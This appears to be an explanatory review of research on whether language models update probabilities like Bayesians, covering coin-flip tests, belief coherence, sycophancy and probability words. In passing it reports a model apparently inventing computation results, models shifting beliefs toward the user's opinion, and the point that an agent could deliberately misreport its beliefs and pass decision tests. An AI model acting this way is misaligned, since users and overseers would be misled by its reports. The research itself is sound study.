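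With Python, Gemini wrote a correct program that drew a million samples for each protein. Its remaining error was no larger than expected from random sampling, and over the full set of runs it matched the ideal Bayesian. Not every model invents results, since Gemma-4-31B recognised that it couldn't run code and went straight to an approximation. But a user can't tell from the answer alone whether Gemini's results were invented, because all of its columns add up to 100% and look equally precise.

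### The same question in separate conversations

Before measuring posteriors, Filbry and colleagues tested whether the models' stated probabilities obey the basic rules of probability. They used Dutch books, which are sets of bets that each look fair at the stated probabilities but together guarantee a loss. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and, in a separate conversation, an 88% chance that China would not. A bookmaker could sell the model a ticket on each outcome for a total of 1.23, and exactly one ticket would pay 1.

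Researchers gave the models 30 sets of questions about future events. Some sets tested whether a model's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100%, some whether it rates a broader event at least as probable as a narrower one, and some whether it gives the same probability for two wordings of the same event. Gemini broke the rule about broader events when it gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of the Donbass and an 80% chance of controlling at least 75% of it. When each question was asked in its own conversation, the violation rate was above half for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions were asked together in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one case in 30 for Gemma-4-31B.

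The figures for separate conversations exaggerate the problem somewhat, because Filbry and colleagues counted every deviation, however small, and sampled the answers with some randomness. A model that gives 30% one time and 32% the next breaks the rule about wordings, although nobody would act differently on the two numbers. The low rates within a conversation understate the problem, because a model with its earlier answer of 35% in its context can get a consistent answer by subtraction. Still, the gap between 35% and 12% for Taiwan is far too large to dismiss as noise. An agent system that asks for a prior in one call and a posterior in another should include the prior in the second call instead of relying on the model to reproduce it.

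### Evidence that arrives a piece at a time

Each ProteinWorld prompt repeats the whole history of results, but an agent in conversation often gets its evidence a piece at a time. Researchers usually test this second case with a biased coin, because the exact answer is simple to calculate. A Bayesian who initially treats every possible bias as equally likely expects the next flip to be heads with probability (heads + 1)/(flips + 2). After eight heads in ten flips, that is 9/12, or 75%.

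*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability that small open models from 2024 and earlier gave to "heads" as the next word. With no information about the coin, every model favoured heads. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt had little effect. Models without instruction training stayed at roughly 60% to 80% heads whatever the stated percentage. Instruction-trained models did somewhat better, chiefly when the stated percentage was 0% or 100%.

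Showing the models example flips worked better than stating the percentage. Three examples brought a clear improvement, but even 100 did not remove the error. To see how the models weighted the examples, Gupta and colleagues used a sequence of 100 flips in which the coin had a 75% chance of heads for the first half and a 75% chance of tails for the second. They then fitted a version of Bayes' rule in which each flip loses a fixed share of its weight whenever a new one arrives. Flips kept 88% of their weight per step in Llama-3.1-8B, an effective memory of about eight flips, and 47% in the instruction-trained version, a memory of about two.

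Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models update in a broadly Bayesian way and that most of the error comes from poor priors. That conclusion is generous for a model with a memory of only two flips. Some discounting of older flips makes sense when the coin changes, as it did here, but an agent that pools five impressions of one candidate should not discount the early ones. *Everything Is Prediction*, a review of machine learning as Bayesian inference, notes that models' predictions also depend on the order of the examples in the prompt, which should not matter when the examples are interchangeable.

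*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed seven open models 100 flips of coins that land on heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, one flip per turn. The models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, had 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, and predate the spread of reasoning modes. Their estimates generally moved in the right direction, and larger models separated the three coins more clearly. But the smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models' often moved too far towards 0 or 100%.

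Accuracy also depended on how many coin flips the models saw at a time, especially for small models. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was off by an average of 26 percentage points with one flip per turn, 15 points with ten flips per turn and 18 points with all 100 flips in one message. The prompts included running totals of heads and tails, so the errors did not come from miscounting.

The larger models may also appear overconfident because of how Samanta and colleagues measured belief. They asked each model to predict the next flip with a single letter, and took the probability the model gave that letter as its belief. If a coin lands on heads 75% of the time, the best prediction is heads every time, so a model that always chose heads would answer the question correctly but be scored as highly overconfident. Samanta and colleagues accept that such questions don't measure a model's beliefs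 directly. The test would be worth repeating with the models asked for a percentage.

In a second task, the models saw 50 film ratings from one user and had to decide which of four types of viewer the user was, then predict the user's rating for another film. The score is the total variation distance, which is how much probability would have to move to turn the model's answer into the exact one. For example, saying 80% instead of 57% is a distance of 23 points. For the type of viewer, the distance fell from 61 points in the smallest Llama model to 45 in the largest. For the new rating, it rose from 28 to 53 between the same two models and reached 66 in the largest Qwen model.

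Samanta and colleagues infer that larger models are better at working out which type of user they have but don't reliably use this in their predictions. The rating figures are weak evidence for this because the prompts gave only each type's average rating for each film and left out the film to be predicted, while the Bayesian reference used full rating distributions for every film, including that one. A model could therefore update perfectly on what it had read and still make predictions far from the reference. Better evidence is that several models predicted more accurately when told which type they had themselves judged most likely, which would not happen if they were already making full use of that judgment.

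Two further tasks in BayesBench have no exact posterior. In one, models judged the urgency of medical cases from messages by simulated patients, some of whom exaggerated or played down their symptoms. The strongest models gave about 80% probability to the patient's true reporting style. But even when patients described their symptoms accurately, the seven models misjudged 54% to 95% of the cases that were urgent but not emergencies, often calling them emergencies. In the other task, models assessed who was at fault in a personal dispute. The models were more lenient towards the person telling the story when they talked with that person than when they read the same facts in a neutral form.

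### Training on the answers of an ideal Bayesian

Reasoning and code improve updating without changing the model itself. Qiu, Sha and colleagues instead retrained the models in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025; published in *Nature Communications* in 2026). In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, then learns which flight the user preferred. The user has fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. There are 624 possible users, all equally likely at the start, so a program can apply Bayes' rule exactly. This program is right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.

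Untrained models learned very little. Gemma 2 9B was right 37% of the time after both one round and five, not far above the 33% expected from random guessing. Asking the models to reason step by step did not meaningfully improve results, nor did writing the flights as plain numbers or extending the game to 30 rounds.

Qiu and colleagues then trained two versions of each of three models on recorded games. One version learned from an oracle that knew the user's preferences and always recommended the right flight. The other learned from the ideal Bayesian, which was often wrong in the early rounds. The table shows final-round accuracy, including on two tasks that the models had not trained on.

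| Task and model | Untrained | Oracle's answers | Bayesian's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights: Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Flights: Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Flights: Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| Hotels: Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Hotels: Llama 3 8B | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| Hotels: Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Web shopping: Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 61% | 73% |
| Web shopping: Llama 3 8B | 59% | 63% | 70% |
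| Web shopping: Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 66% | 69% |

Models trained on the Bayesian's answers, which are sometimes wrong, did better in every row than models trained on the oracle's. After one round, the evidence doesn't yet identify the user's preferences, so a model that copies the oracle has to give answers that nothing in the conversation supports. The Bayesian's answers are always the best guess from evidence the model has also seen, so the model can learn the pattern. After training on the Bayesian's answers, the models made the same choice as the ideal Bayesian about 80% of the time. The trained Gemma model also adjusted more after informative choices, such as one between two flights that differ in a single feature, while the original model did not.

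The trained models also did well with real people. Qiu and colleagues recruited 500 participants, whose choices often contradicted their stated preferences. Untrained models started with good accuracy but didn't improve over the rounds. People's tastes are fairly predictable, and *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) explains that untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. The models with Bayesian training improved as they saw more choices and outperformed the ideal assistant, whose likelihoods didn't allow for inconsistent users.

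### A habit of updating or a textbook exercise

Solving ProteinWorld shows that an agent can recognise a Bayesian problem and do the calculation. The prompt gives the prior and all the distributions, then asks for a probability for each protein. Because the names are invented, the agent cannot have memorised the answers, but it could have learned the method from statistics textbooks. To show that an agent updates habitually, an experiment would also have to find it updating when nobody asks for a probability.

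The button game is some evidence of such a habit, because the players only have to name a button. The optimal choice, both when pressing and in the final answer, is the available button with the highest posterior, so an agent that kept track of the posterior could use it for both. But extended reasoning reduced the loss from poor inference by 10.9 points and the loss from poor pressing by only 3.0. One model that Guiomar and colleagues examined wrote more text when choosing what to press than when giving its final answer. The models may have known the posterior and wrongly believed that they should explore other buttons, or they may have worked it out properly only when asked for the final answer. The success rates alone don't show which explanation is right.

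*Bayesian Teaching* offers the clearest example of models failing to update when a problem doesn't look like a probability exercise. Its prompts contain no probabilities, and step-by-step prompting didn't help. But the models were from 2024 and early 2025, and Qiu and colleagues leave open how models with trained reasoning modes would do. The transfer to hotels and shopping suggests that training can teach models something more general than a method for choosing flights. The shopping results are stronger evidence of this, because the hotel task has almost the same structure as the flight task. In the shopping task, Bayesian training has a smaller advantage over oracle training, only 3 points for Qwen.

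*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) finds that large models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, come fairly close to Bayesian updating in a simulated courtroom without being told to. They responded more to stronger evidence and were partly unaffected by its order. The remaining departures from Bayes' rule persisted when the prompt told the models to follow it, which suggests that the models were not simply failing to notice that the rule applied.

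There is strong evidence that models with a reasoning mode can solve explicit Bayesian problems. The newest models in Filbry and colleagues' test, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, are open models of moderate size, so larger systems probably do at least as well on the simple task. The evidence that LLMs generally update this way is weaker and comes mostly from older models.

The buttons, the simulated flight users and the worked protein examples all start from equal priors, so like the hiring example they can't reveal base-rate neglect. *DIAG* (2026), which describes a method for training models in mathematics, gives an example of this error. One machine makes 60% of a factory's items and has a defect rate of 5%, and another makes 40% with a defect rate of 3%. Asked for the probability that a defective item came from the first machine, the model in training compared only the defect rates and answered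 5/8. The correct answer is 5/7. The model then checked that 5/8 and 3/8 add up to one, but normalized probabilities do so even when the priors are left out. If the first machine made only 1% of the items, the shortcut would still give 62.5%, while the correct answer would be 1.7%.

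## Whether a model's beliefs fit each other and its choices

An exact posterior exists only when somebody has fixed the prior and the likelihoods, which isn't the case for most questions people ask a model. Suppose the recruiter receives a warm reference letter. Nobody knows how often qualified candidates get such letters, so there is no correct posterior to compare with. A researcher can still ask the model for its own figures. If the model gives a prior of 30% and estimates that 60% of qualified and 20% of unqualified candidates would get such a letter, Bayes' rule implies a posterior of 0.18/(0.18 + 0.14), or 56%. If the model instead gives a posterior of 75%, its four numbers are inconsistent, although we can't tell which is wrong.

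A model's stated probabilities often conflict across conversations even when there is no new evidence, as Filbry and colleagues found with their Dutch books. These tests ask for each number in a separate conversation, so some of the measured inconsistency will come from that instability and not from bad updating.

### Coherence in the probabilities of text

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient uses the probabilities a language model assigns to text, so the model doesn't have to state any. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a phrase gives the probability of the whole phrase. To get the prior in the example about novelists, Imran and colleagues gave the model some conversation history and the words "My favourite author is", then read off the probabilities of the two names. For the likelihoods,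 they inserted a name and read off the probability of the remark about "social observers". For the posterior, they put the remark first and read off the probabilities of the names again.

GPT-4o wrote the material for ten categories like this one, which gave 6,460 comparisons for each model. The table shows the smallest and largest models Imran and colleagues list for each family. The last column gives the share of cases where the belief moved in the direction the model's own likelihoods implied.

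| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.6 | 0.48 and 0.60 | 0.35 and 0.33 | 64% and 68% |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12 | 0.51 and 0.68 | 0.34 and 0.40 | 64% and 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 and 10 | 0.59 and 0.69 | 0.30 and 0.35 | 70% and 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 and 8 | 0.66 and 0.74 | 0.38 and 0.46 | 74% and 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 and 15 | 0.67 and 0.74 | 0.39 and 0.48 | 74% and 76% |

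Larger models are more coherent. Across all the models tested, the coefficient correlates at 0.91 with the logarithm of the parameter count. But the slope is far below 1 for every model, so each one updated less than its own likelihoods implied. At the highest slope in the table, evidence that should raise a 50% prior to 80% raises it to only 66%.

Imran and colleagues don't know why the slopes are so low. They found lower slopes where the evidence was less probable text, and suspect this is part of the cause. Noise in the measured likelihoods would also flatten the slopes, so the figures aren't proof of conservatism. The models all date from 2024 or earlier and weren't trained to follow instructions, so they differ from the agents people now use.

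Two later projects found the opposite error, in which models overreact to new evidence. *AutoDiscovery*, a system for open-ended scientific research, has to measure how strongly a model believes a hypothesis before and after an experiment. In one example from *AutoDiscovery* (2025), the model's strong initial belief dropped to 0.51 when the prompt included the experimental evidence, but a program that combined the prior and the evidence by Bayes' rule got 0.74. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses the fact that a Bayesian can't predict the direction of their own next update. The reasoning models' updates were predictable because the models overreacted to new data and overwrote most of their prior at the first step.

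### The debate about implicit Bayesian inference

The coherence test compares two sentences in both orders, with the author's name before the remark and after it. Order makes no difference to a Bayesian, but a language model reads from left to right, and its design doesn't guarantee the same result for both orders. The same issue arises in an older debate about in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its parameters.

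*Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* sets out the case for treating in-context learning as Bayesian, but objects that training only weakly constrains what a model does with unfamiliar prompts, so the Bayesian behaviour may not carry over to them. The case for the Bayesian view is that training text comes from many kinds of source, so the best possible predictor of the next word has to infer which kind the text came from. A model trained to predict well should therefore learn to make this inference, even if no step of its computation looks like Bayes' rule.

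Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the claim using the martingale property, which means that imagining further data should not, on average, change a prediction. After eight heads in ten flips, the Bayesian in the earlier coin example puts the chance of heads at 75%. If they imagine one more flip, that chance becomes 77% after heads and 69% after tails. Weighted by the chances of heads and tails, the average is still 75%.

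Falck and colleagues show why this matters with the example of a drug company that stops a 100-patient trial halfway and has a model generate the other 50 patients. If the model violates the property, its conclusion about the drug can drift because of the patients it made up, and can depend on the order in which it generated them.

In their main coin experiment, Falck and colleagues showed models 50 flips and had them generate either 25 or 100 more. Over 25 flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Violations were more common over 100 flips. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a version in which sentences reported patients' symptoms and diagnoses. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The long runs are weaker evidence for this because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of making an error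 at each flip has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 flips. The models tested are also old (Llama 2, Mistral 7B and OpenAI's models up to GPT-4).

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models violate the property but ask how much less accurate this makes them. Suppose the correct probability of heads is 75%, and a model's answer is 85% for one order of the flips and 65% for another. The average of the two answers is correct, though each is off by 10 percentage points. They prove that the expected error from using one order equals the error of the average over orders plus a penalty for not averaging, which is never negative. They measure error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

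The total error was small for Qwen 2.5 models. After 256 flips, predictions differed from the Bayesian ones by an average of about 4 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model and about 3 for the 14-billion-parameter model. However, counting heads gives almost the same prediction as Bayes' rule after that many flips. Short sequences distinguish the two better, because someone who only counts gives zero probability to any outcome that hasn't occurred yet. The Qwen models give such outcomes some probability, as a Bayesian would.

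An agent that receives its evidence in one order benefits little from being right on average across orders, unless the program running it submits the evidence in several orders and averages the answers. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) describes the effect of order more specifically. All the models in that paper gave older evidence less weight, as did the models that Gupta and colleagues tested on coins. After the researchers accounted for this discounting, the remaining error was typically less than 13% of the total.

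In the coin experiments, the model has to get its prior from training and its evidence from examples, and it isn't asked to calculate anything. The recruiter's prompt states the prior and the likelihoods, so the model can apply a formula. A model could therefore fail the martingale test and still calculate the recruiter's 57% correctly in its reasoning. It could also pass the test and get the calculation wrong, since the models in the coin experiments learned more from example flips than from a stated bias.

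### When the user has an opinion

Other researchers ask the model for all the probabilities. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) did this with GPT-4o and a Claude model, using a scenario about doctors and nurses. The stated posteriors were close to those implied by the models' own priors and likelihoods. But they also depended on the order of the questions, and the priors and likelihoods looked more like the output of a rule than like graded judgements. Consistency is easier when estimates are extreme, because if a model assigns a piece of evidence a probability of 1 under one state and 0 under the other, the posterior needs no real calculation.

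Consistency is harder to maintain when the user takes a side. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user too readily, is hard to measure because a user's opinion can be real evidence. If a colleague who has worked with the candidate says they are qualified, the recruiter should become more confident. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by comparing three prompts. The first contains only the evidence, the second adds that a named person believes the outcome will occur, and the third replaces the name with "I". It measures sycophancy as the extra shift in the model's belief when the name becomes "I". The questions were about how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether it was acceptable in a given culture.

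Small models were far more sycophantic. From a starting probability of 50%, the average extra movement would take Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters to 76% and the 3-billion-parameter version to 65%. GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 would reach only 52%. GPT-4o mini did respond to opinions, though, and the named person's opinion moved its probability about four times as far as changing that person to the user did.

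Atwell and colleagues also compared each answer with the posterior implied by the model's own prior and likelihoods. Moving towards the user's opinion necessarily increased the error when a model had already moved too far, and usually reduced it when the model had not moved far enough. These effects can cancel, so a test of overall error alone can miss the influence of the user's opinion. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the opinion raised the error by 0.03 in cases where the model had moved too far and lowered it by 0.09 in cases where it had not moved far enough, but the overall error hardly changed. The comparison assumes that the user's opinion has no value as evidence, so if the user knows something relevant, it could count a justified update as an error.

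They then trained the smallest Llama model to give answers that fit its own prior and likelihoods. With one of the two training methods, the extra response to the user, measured in log odds, fell from 1.16 to 0.12. The model had learned to treat the user and the named person nearly alike, mostly because its response to the named person rose from about zero to 0.66.

### Consistent and wrong

A model can pass every test of this kind and still have inaccurate beliefs. Suppose it estimates that 90% of qualified and 30% of unqualified candidates make a good impression, when the true figures are 80% and 60%. With a 50% prior, its estimates imply a 75% probability that a candidate who makes a good impression is qualified. A model that reports 60% instead violates Bayes' rule, but its answer is much closer to the correct 57% than the consistent answer of 75%. A model that treats all evidence as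 equally likely in both states is also consistent, even though it never updates its beliefs.

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, found that this happens in practice. They treat a model as a rule for processing information that turns a prior and some evidence into a posterior. Their measure, the information processing gap, is how far that posterior deviates from the Bayesian update. They tried several ways of having models incorporate evidence. Some produced almost exactly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often performed better on the task than exact Bayesian ones.

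Exact updating can only lose to a heuristic in this way if the probabilities it uses are wrong. Chen and colleagues therefore conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is faulty. The finding is also a reason not to train for consistency alone, as the experiment with the small Llama model did. If a model's likelihoods are bad, such training would teach it to rely on them more closely and reach the wrong answer.

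### Whether stated probabilities account for decisions

An agent's beliefs matter mainly through their effect on what it does. Yamin and colleagues tested whether models' stated probabilities explain their medical decisions about structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and crying in children. For each patient, the model stated a probability and, in a separate conversation, chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. The researchers used 200 cases per area and repeated each one five times.

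The table shows how much adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was really ill. Ideally, the decision would add nothing. A slightly negative figure means it didn't help.

| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 10% | 7% | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
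| DeepSeek-R1 | 22% | −3% | 2% | 0% | 5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15% | 11% | 5% | 30% | 15% |

A more sensitive statistical test found that, in every area, every model's decisions contained some information that its stated probabilities did not capture. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, there was usually little of it. Yamin and colleagues call these discrepancies small, which is fair as an average but not for heart disease. GPT-5's heart disease figure is lower with high reasoning, so more reasoning may help it reach the same assessment in both conversations, but the estimates are too uncertain to be sure.

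A model that makes the same decision about every patient would also show no gap, so Yamin and colleagues checked whether decisions shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. They found a clear shift in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and area. In six others the evidence was too weak to tell, and Llama's decisions about fever did not shift consistently. Results on this second test were weakest for diabetes, where GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had almost no gap in the first.

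Models that did well on these tests could still give probabilities that didn't fit each other. The overall probability that a patient is ill should equal the average of the probabilities for patients with and without some other attribute, weighted by how common that attribute is. The models generally violated this rule by more than a simple statistical model trained on the true probabilities did, and no language model was consistently best. An agent can therefore act on its stated beliefs even when they are incoherent.

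Passing both decision tests shows only that the model behaves like some reasonable decision maker who holds the stated belief. Yamin and colleagues note that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass. The tests also don't show that the model shares the user's preferences. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that another paper by Yamin and others found that models tend to revert to their own preferences when a user specifies different ones. A hiring agent might therefore state 57% correctly and still hire after the recruiter has told it that a bad hire costs twice what a good one gains.

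### From observation to belief to action

When an agent makes a poor decision, it may have misread the evidence or failed to act on what it inferred. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* tries to separate these failures by examining the internals of three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played three games: a repeated two-player game, a form of poker, and The Chameleon, a party game in which one player doesn't know the secret word. In the repeated game, both players choose A or B each round, and the opponent picks A with a fixed probability that the model must infer from past rounds.

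The researchers trained a probe, a simple linear formula, to predict hidden facts such as the opponent's strategy from the model's internal activity just before it moved. In four of the five tasks, the probe was more accurate than the belief the model stated when asked. Because they had trained the probe on the correct answers, it might have inferred the hidden facts itself instead of reading them from the model, so they also trained the same kind of formula on the raw information in the prompt. This second formula was nearly as accurate as the probe at predicting the opponent's strategy, which is little more than a count of past moves, but stayed near chance when the hidden fact required a more complex calculation. The models therefore seem to work out some things that they fail to report.

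These internal beliefs became less Bayesian as a game went on. The researchers calculated the coherence coefficient for each round, using the true likelihoods instead of the model's own. The coefficient for internal beliefs fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the repeated game and by the third turn of the other two games. In the repeated game, Llama's updates were about the right size at first but later became too small. Stated beliefs were less coherent than internal ones in the early rounds, and their coherence also declined.

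The models also made poor use of what they had inferred. In about 95% of repeated games, the best reply to the belief that the probe decoded would have earned more than the model's own play. This figure overstates the problem because it counts any gain, however small, and even a model that gives the better action a 98% chance loses a little. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama's play closed only 34% of the gap between random choice and the best possible play, and acting on the decoded belief would have closed 96% of the rest.

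Some of this loss has causes other than a failure to use beliefs. The payoffs were random numbers between 0 and 10. If each was drawn independently, then in half of the games one action is better whatever the opponent does, and a player can choose correctly without any belief about the opponent. Part of the loss came from a preference for the letter A. The models often gave the best action a probability above 90% when it was labeled A, but much less when it was labeled B. Putting the decoded belief into the prompt reduced this bias and had a large effect on the models' choices, but it didn't reliably improve their payoffs.

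The prompt for the repeated game told the models to reply with only a single letter, so the results describe quick decisions better than reasoned ones. Newer models do better. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between belief and action largely closed in games with two actions but reappeared in games with three.

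## How models turn probability words into numbers

When a prompt gives probabilities in words, an agent's answer depends on both how it interprets the words and how it updates. Researchers can measure the interpretation separately by asking the model what percentage a word like "likely" stands for, without giving it a signal to update on. Dictionaries don't assign percentages to these words, so researchers compare the model's number with the numbers people give.

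### What people mean by the words

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies judged an attack on Yugoslavia that year to be a "serious possibility". In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalls that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had meant, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

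Kent's remedy was a fixed scale. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12. Below "chances about even", "probably not" meant 30% and "almost certainly not" meant 7%. He gave "possible" no number because he wanted analysts to keep it for events whose odds they could not estimate. He conceded that in ordinary speech the word often means a low probability, somewhere below 40%, 30% or 20%.

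Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, compiled 20 studies of what people already meant by 52 probability expressions, whereas Kent prescribed how to use them. The participants were mainly students, medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, average readings varied only modestly between studies, but "possible" had distinctly different meanings for different people. Mosteller and Youtz also found that adding "very" roughly halves the distance to the end of the scale, so if "likely" means 70%, "very likely" means about 85%.

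Individuals can disagree a lot about what a probability word means even when the average estimate is stable. In the survey behind the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words*, the typical range was 10% to 30% for "unlikely" and 60% to 75% for "probable". In an online quiz with more than 5,000 participants, described in Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, the phrase with the widest spread was "realistic possibility", which UK intelligence analysts officially define as 40% to 50%. More than half of the estimates were multiples of 10, so a gap of a few points between a model and a person often isn't meaningful.

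### The first tests on models

Early language models could barely tell probability words apart. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (Sileo and Moens, 2022) tested GPT-2 and RoBERTa, both with well under a billion parameters. Each test item had a short scene and a conclusion whose probability people had already rated. The model had to choose between a sentence with a fitting probability word and one with a word at least 40 percentage points off. Human annotators chose correctly 89.5% of the time, RoBERTa 53% and GPT-2 46%, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on such examples raised RoBERTa's score to 84%, so even a small model could learn the task.

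By 2024 the models gave sensible percentages, but often not the ones people gave. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the 123 people in the Illinois survey on 17 expressions. GPT-4's median matched the human one for "almost certain" and "about even", but differed by 10 percentage points for "probable" and 15 for "likely". Although GPT-4 is the more capable model, it was no closer to people than GPT-3.5. Its answers differed significantly from theirs for 12 expressions, and GPT-3.5's for 11. Kejriwal suggests in an article on AIhub that models may average over conflicting uses of a word in their training text.

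### Eleven expressions and nineteen models

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, ran a similar test on newer models. They tested 19 models, ranging from Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 expressions from "impossible" to "certain". The models replied with a whole number from 0 to 100, either alone or with a reason in three or four sentences. The prompt explained what 0, 50 and 100 meant, because some models in preliminary trials had treated higher numbers as less likely. Each model answered each question ten times.

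On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people do, and their numbers almost perfectly matched people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was at "possible", where the models averaged about 51% and people about 37%.

That gap is less serious than it looks, because human readings of "possible" cluster near zero and near 50%, the two uses that Kent described. Few people mean the 37% average, and the models' 51% is close to the higher cluster. The size of the gap also depends on which human ratings are used. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pooled human ratings of 115 expressions from several older studies and got 46% for "possible", which would cut the gap to 5 points. The prompt may also have contributed, since it described 50 as a coin flip, and a model with no firm reading of a word could easily default to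 that number.

The models also gave higher readings than people did for the other words, except the three fixed points, but the differences were smaller. Pairs of opposites give an idea of the size, because the readings for "likely" and "unlikely" would add up to 100 if the words were exact complements.

| Pair | Sum of people's readings | Sum of models' readings |
|---|---|---|
| impossible, certain | 98 | 99.9 |
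| very unlikely, very likely | 93 | 95.7 |
| improbable, probable | 84 | 91.3 |
| unlikely, likely | 85 | 95.7 |

The probabilities that models assign to "unlikely" and "likely" add up to 11 points more than those people assign, an average shift of about 5 points per word. To people, "unlikely to be qualified" implies a probability of being qualified 15 points lower than "likely to be unqualified" does. To the models, the difference is only 4 points. This smaller difference helps if someone stating a prior in a prompt means the same thing by both phrases, but if they chose "unlikely" for its stronger meaning, the agent will miss part of that meaning.

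Petridis and colleagues tested whether negative words such as "unlikely" shifted more than positive ones. The difference was about 2 points, at the edge of statistical significance, when the models gave only a number, and it wasn't significant when they also gave reasons. Petridis and colleagues rightly call the result suggestive.

Asking for a reason made most models' answers more consistent across attempts, but it increased the differences between models and did not remove the upward shift. It also introduced some odd failures. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes gave "impossible" a probability of 50%, and once 90%. GPT-oss-20b gave 1% for "almost certain" because it estimated how likely the prompt's wording was to occur in ordinary text. Several of the strongest models became less consistent on "possible", perhaps because their explanations drew on both of the word's meanings.

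However, these results provide little evidence about how reasoning affects the number a model assigns to a probability word, because the required format put the number before the reason. A model that fills in the fields in that order picks the number without reasoning first, unless it does so in hidden text.

Ten answers per word is a small sample for the erratic models. If a model's answers have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of ten has a standard error of about 3 points, so a 5-point shift in one small model could be chance. For the steadier models, whose answers barely vary, the main weakness is that Petridis and colleagues used only one wording of the question. Their human norms also come from studies that are at least 36 years old.

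### From number to word and back

Agents that work together also have to put their own probabilities into words. Petridis and colleagues tested this by giving a model a number and asking for the word or short phrase that best described it. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for the number. If a model is given 43%, answers "somewhat unlikely" and then reads that phrase as 35%, its round-trip error is 8 points. They tested each model five times on each of 30 random numbers.

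A model that ignores the number, always answers "even chance" and reads that phrase as 50% has an average error of 25 points, because a random number from 0 to 100 is on average 25 points from 50. An error near 25 therefore means that the phrase is no more useful than a constant answer. The 25-point benchmark is stricter than 33 points, the average difference between two random numbers in that range.

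A model that uses only k different values has an average error of at least 25/k points, even if it spaces them perfectly. GPT-5.4 returned nine different values, so its average error is at least 2.8 points.

| Model | Values returned | Lowest possible error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
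| GPT-5.4 mini | 15 | 1.7 | 9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 2.1 | 27.7 |

The last three models and Qwen 14B did worse than the constant answer. But with only 30 numbers, the constant answer's score could easily be 2 or 3 points away from 25, so these models may only have matched it. Petridis and colleagues also shuffled each model's answers 5,000 times to see how often a random pairing scored as well as the original one. For Mistral 7B, about one shuffle in ten did, so its answers may have been unrelated to the numbers.

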